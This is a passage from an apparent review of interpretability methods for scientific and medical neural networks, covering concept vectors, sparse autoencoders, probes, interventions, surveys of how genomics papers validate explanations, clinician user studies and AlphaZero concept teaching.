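The result is positive for every image, so the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, even though the network ignores the concept. Repeating the calculation with new random pictures would not correct the score, because the examples of irregular borders would still be dark.

Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a published use of concept vectors in skin cancer diagnosis and found that entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable. They also found that the choice of pictures without the concept could change a vector's meaning substantially. They suggest comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any scores. If the vectors for "irregular border" and "dark" point in similar directions, the researcher can collect pale lesions with irregular borders and dark ones with smooth borders, then compute the vectors again.

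Position can also become part of a concept. If every example has stripes on the left, the vector may represent only stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues built separate vectors for left and right to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders need no example pictures, but they return latents for any network, trained or not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Heap and colleagues (2025) found apparently interpretable latents even in transformers with random weights. In Simon and Zou's shuffled protein network, by contrast, some latents matched single amino acids but none matched annotated concepts.

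The two findings are compatible. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so simple patterns survive and people can name them, but matching an annotated binding site is harder. Researchers comparing a trained network with random ones should therefore count annotated concepts, as Simon and Zou did, rather than rely on a general impression that latents look meaningful.

Retraining the autoencoder can also change its latents. Suppose a protein model represents a motif in the same direction wherever it occurs. One training run could assign the motif a single latent, and another could assign it two, one for motifs near the start of a protein and one for motifs near the end. Both would reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same sparsity penalty, so their training loss would be the same. This is an example of the non-uniqueness that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*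 warns about. A biologist could train several autoencoders from different starting points and follow up only the latents that keep reappearing, as with motifs from repeatedly trained DNA models.

When labels exist, the natural alternative to a sparse autoencoder is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations. A trained classifier may detect a known concept better, as it did for prophages in the genome model Evo 2. An autoencoder is more useful when there are no labels, but that is also when its latents are hardest to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) in which sparse autoencoders often failed to generalise to other settings or tasks.

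Researchers have been slower to test concept explanations on scientific models than to use them. Zhou and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the methods that biologists apply to genomic models, but their audit of five DNA-binding proteins tested only methods that score positions in a sequence.

### Present in the network or used by it

Even a perfect probe shows only that a concept is present in the activations. Take a network that reads heartbeats and has one unit for the height of the T wave and another for its timing, with

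output = 3 × height + 0 × timing.

A probe can read the timing exactly, although the output does not depend on it. To find out what the network uses, a researcher has to intervene on the activations, as Simon and Zou did with their latents. Raising the height from 1 to 2 raises the output from 3 to 6, while changing the timing has no effect.

Three experiments in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggest that probes may often find information the network never had to compute. In the first, probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. In the second, which probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. In the third, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations for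 their names. It explained about 45% of the variance from the token embeddings alone, before the first layer. When the layers after the embeddings were given random weights, a probe on the final layer still explained 38%. The trained model's final layers beat that baseline, so the model had added some geographical structure. A probe could probably also read the proportion of G and C from a DNA network with random weights, because that proportion is a simple sum over the input.

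Bottleneck models can also contain concepts they do not use. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information about the label a model's predicted concepts carried than their true values did. A standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth model, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in them would do little to improve its predictions. Judged by leakage alone, ECBM would seem the most trustworthy of the four. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga treats correction as the test of whether a model uses its concepts, since giving a model their true values should improve its predictions if it reasons with them.

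A network may use a concept even if an intervention on that concept has no effect. In a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 changes nothing because B is still 1, just as deleting one of a gene's two interchangeable binding sites changes nothing. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1. Researchers should therefore test adding a concept where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. Larger networks may have back-up routes that operate only in some circumstances, and nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal them.

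An intervention's effect on the output can also be misleading. Moving the activations along the entangled vector (0.8, 0.6) would raise the network's output, but only because the move also makes the lesion "darker". Comparing the result with that of another intervention, such as changing darkness alone, guards against this. In Simon and Zou's collagen experiment, the latents for glycine in general served as such a control.

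The same test would suit the weather model's unit that becomes active where atmospheric rivers occur. A researcher could set that unit to zero during a storm, switch it on in calm conditions, and compare the resulting forecast changes with those from altering other units by similar amounts. If the forecast changed no more than it did for the other units, calling this one an atmospheric river unit would not explain the forecast, although the model might still use atmospheric rivers in some other way.

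## Surveys, user studies and the case for actionable concepts

Few researchers test explanations in ways that could prove them wrong, such as switching units on and off. Zhou and colleagues, who audited attribution maps for five DNA-binding proteins, also surveyed how biologists use and check explanations.

### What 3,575 genomics papers did

They searched a database of scientific papers for abstracts that contained terms of three kinds: explanation (such as "interpretability", "SHAP" or "attention mechanism"), biology ("genome", "protein") and modelling ("deep learning", or any word beginning with "predict"). The search returned 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025, too many to read by hand, so they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to extract information from the full texts. For each paper, it recorded the explanation methods, any reason for choosing them, how the researchers had checked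 the results, and how many successes and failures they reported. The prompt included ten examples prepared by hand. One author then checked the output for 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with 98% of it.

Most of the papers (86%) used a single explanation method. In nearly half, someone judged by eye whether the highlighted regions made sense. Most of the others used indirect evidence, such as existing binding data. Only 2.81%, about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory. Most papers described one to three successes and did not say how many other cases the researchers had examined.

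The 98% agreement shows that the language model read the papers accurately, but not that all the papers belonged in the survey. The main text describes no step for removing irrelevant search results, and many networks contain an attention mechanism only because it improves their predictions. The exact percentages are uncertain, but laboratory tests are clearly rare. Even if half the papers were irrelevant and none of those included a laboratory test, the share of relevant papers with one would still be below 6%.

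Zhou and colleagues propose a framework with three levels of effort.

| Effort | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Low, for every paper | Use at least three methods of different kinds and report how well they agree; compare the scores with random ones; choose numerical measures before looking at the explanations; report results for the whole test set |
| Moderate, on a computer | Delete the highest-scoring positions, or keep only those, and compare the effect with that of random positions; repeat for different kinds of sequence and levels of confidence |
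| High, in the laboratory | Choose targets from the whole range of scores, register them in advance, include controls and report failures |

Most of the framework's advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow. However, under the framework, researchers should also stop if their methods strongly disagree, on the grounds that the explanations are then probably unreliable. Researchers should first check whether the methods measure the same thing, since Integrated Gradients and mutagenesis disagree about the gene with two interchangeable binding sites even though both are correct.

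Machine-learning researchers have similar habits. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explanation from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. The survey found that 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. These figures are rougher than those for genomics, because the team checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of those.

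The team also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Twenty-six said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, though it is hard to tell how much they really helped without a check on quality.

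Moshkovitz and colleagues want the field to put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. Their checklist covers whether a paper defines its goal, makes claims that an experiment could refute, tests faithfulness, names a real use and evaluates the explanation in that use. They consider the objection that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive accuracy, and that explanation research has none. That is fair for the field as a whole, but in genomics, laboratory experiments can provide such a measure, and the methods that turn attribution maps into motifs have improved without an agreed definition of explanation.

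### What doctors do with explanations

Most user studies with experts come from medicine. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to read 25 brain scans and distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, from lower-grade tumours. For each scan, the surgeons first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing a network's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The team had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best in their computer tests of faithfulness.

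| Information available | Mean accuracy | Answers changed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% | – |
| Scan and prediction | 87.7% | 44 of 759 (36 correctly, 8 wrongly) |
| Scan, prediction and map | 88.5% | 13 of 759 (9 correctly, 4 wrongly) |

The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the map was not. The network alone was right on 88% of the scans, about as often as the surgeons were with its help. To do better, they would have had to recognise the three scans it got wrong, and the map did not enable them to do this.

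Jin and colleagues conclude from interviews that the maps showed surgeons where to look, but not what the feature was or why it mattered. One surgeon, for example, wondered whether a highlighted patch was necrosis (dead tissue inside the tumour), but more necrosis elsewhere was not highlighted. This is a plausible explanation for the result, but they did not test a map with descriptions added. The fixed order may also have hidden some benefit, since surgeons who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds.

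*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. It counts 23 of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions as showing a positive effect. One of the 23 is the neurosurgeon study, in which nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. The count therefore doesn't separate the benefit of explanations from the benefit of the AI itself.

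The review rated eight studies as low in risk of bias, based on their design and on having at least 20 participants.

| Participants | Explanation | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | SmoothGrad maps | Accuracy | No significant gain over the prediction alone |
| 28 breast cancer clinicians | Probabilities and tumour location | Accuracy, trust, understanding | More detail lowered accuracy and understanding; trust did not change |
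| 45 emergency doctors | Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays | Diagnoses during routine work | No change |
| 27 ophthalmologists | Six kinds of AI output | Actual and self-rated understanding | Doctors often overestimated their understanding |
| 97 clinicians | Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays | Opinions | Favourable |
| 31 clinical geneticists | Saliency maps and explanations specific to a syndrome | Opinions | Favourable |
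| 118 people without medical expertise | Altered images, LIME or LRP | Understanding, trust, satisfaction | Altered images did best |
| 46 clinicians at six hospitals | Concepts for fetal ultrasound | Opinions | Useful in about three quarters of cases |

Attribution maps did well in studies that asked participants for their opinions but poorly in studies that measured their decisions. The only concept-based study in the table asked for opinions, so its good result does not show that concepts improve decisions where maps fail. The altered images, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to change its answer, had the best controlled comparison, but the participants were not doctors.

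The breast cancer study is also weaker evidence against attribution maps than the review suggests. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, gave clinicians the probability of each diagnosis and then a tumour outline from a network trained to find tumours. Neither shows which parts of the image the classifier relied on. The clinicians also saw the explanations in order of increasing detail, so tiredness could have contributed to their lower accuracy at the end.

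Studies of prostate scans allow a closer comparison of maps and concepts. According to Ud Din and colleagues, ten radiologists in one study found attribution maps hard to interpret and of no clinical use, and a companion study found no improvement in detecting lesions. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists an interactive system with concept-based explanations, and reported better understanding, trust and scoring of lesions. But the systems and study designs differed, so the concepts may not account for the better results. In a better-controlled experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, only people who saw scores for named concepts rejected a faulty classifier, though the experiment involved dog breeds rather than medical images.

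A familiar name can also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In a small study by Gallée and colleagues, showing six clinicians scores for named attributes alongside typical examples made them more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. The review discusses this result under attribution methods, but it applies at least as much to concepts. In a larger experiment with 92 radiologists, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps combined with numerical attributes reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so even explanations that look as intended may not help people catch errors.

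### Teaching grandmasters what a network knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts can learn new concepts that a network discovered on its own. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Before each move, it searches possible continuations and chooses the one it rates highest.

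The team compared the network's activations along a chosen continuation, z⁺, with those along a rejected one, z⁻. They then searched for a direction v, with few non-zero entries, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a direction represents something more strongly present in the plan AlphaZero prefers. Many directions meet this condition without being useful, so the team applied two filters. First, to test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it and checked whether that version then chose the final version's moves in new positions. Second, they kept only directions that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, a sign that the concepts might be new to people.

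Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
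| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated the bishop. The weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. A grandmaster had made the natural move, taking the bishop straight to its final square.

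The grandmasters may have learned these specific concepts, or they may just have learned to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. They had a good control for the student network, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen for a concept. A similar control for the grandmasters would have shown whether the choice of puzzles mattered.

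The team found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying them, and the grandmasters never saw names for them. The grandmasters learned from examples and could then apply what they had learned. An explanation can therefore be actionable before anyone has named the concept it describes.

### The argument for actionable domain concepts

The case for explaining models in terms of domain concepts can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

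1. Scientists can learn about a phenomenon from an explanation only if they can test it outside the model.
2. To test it, they need to know what to measure or alter, and which result would count against it.
3. A domain concept usually provides this, because specialists already know how to recognise and measure it. A coloured region often does not.
4. Therefore, if two explanations are equally faithful, the one that names an actionable domain concept is usually more useful for learning about the phenomenon.

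The first premise follows from Oh and Jin's point that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not establish how the phenomenon works. This premise applies to learning about the world but not to finding faults in a model, where a highlighted letter on an X-ray can be enough to prompt a useful test.

The neurosurgeon's question illustrates the other two premises. Suppose the explanation is that the network graded a tumour as glioblastoma because of necrosis. A pathologist can measure necrosis in the tissue, and a researcher can edit it out of the scan. If the prediction stays the same after several such edits, the explanation is probably wrong about the network. If necrosis is equally common in lower-grade tumours, it is a poor guide to the grade. If the explanation is only a coloured patch, a researcher can blank it out and see the prediction change, but will not know whether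 the tissue's brightness, texture or position was responsible.

The third premise depends on what counts as a concept, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that this is often unclear. Pathologists have criteria for necrosis, but a concept defined only by a set of example pictures can change when someone chooses different pictures. The conclusion also assumes that the explanations are equally faithful. If a name is attached to the wrong unit, researchers will design a precise test of the wrong idea, and the study of six clinicians suggests that experts may not notice the mistake.

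Another objection is that describing a model with existing concept names can hide what is new in it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human chess concepts in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Concepts such as control of the centre could be identified with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect. But if they use different concepts, an explanation limited to human ones would leave out much of what makes the network strong.

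This objection holds for fixed lists of concepts. It is less of a problem for methods that extract concepts from the network, as the AlphaZero study did, or that start from an attribution map and look for a name later, as Hui and colleagues did with El Niño. In research meant to discover something, it is therefore better to name concepts after finding them than to consider only those that already have names.

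Concepts also require effort, because specialists have to label examples or check a language model's labels. This effort is easiest to justify when many studies can reuse the labels, as with motif databases.

Requiring a network to predict through named concepts can also reduce its accuracy, as it did for birds and skin lesions. Leakage can restore the accuracy, but it leaves part of the prediction unexplained. This objection applies only to models built around concepts, because concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders can analyse an existing network without changing its predictions.

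Raw features can be actionable in DNA. A biologist can edit a single base in a living cell, so a high score on that base is enough to identify an experiment. When Weilert and colleagues changed two bases in the gene *Btbd11*, they needed the bases' positions more than the motif's name. A radiologist, by contrast, cannot alter the spot in a patient's lung that one pixel shows. Whether a feature is actionable depends on the field's tools, and the third premise, that raw features are not actionable, holds more often for images than for DNA.

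The motif is still useful after the edit, because the biologist can use it to work out where else in the genome to expect the same effect. A result for one base in one cell type is not enough for this by itself. The antibiotic search likewise benefited from a substructure that chemists could look for in other molecules.

This suggests a more direct test than asking experts which explanation they prefer. Researchers could give two groups of biologists the same model and predictions, but show one group base-level maps and the other motifs. Each group would choose and register the same number of edits, and a laboratory would make them all. Researchers should then count how many edits had the predicted effect and how many of the findings also held at new sites, since maps might do as well as motifs on the first measure but worse on the second.
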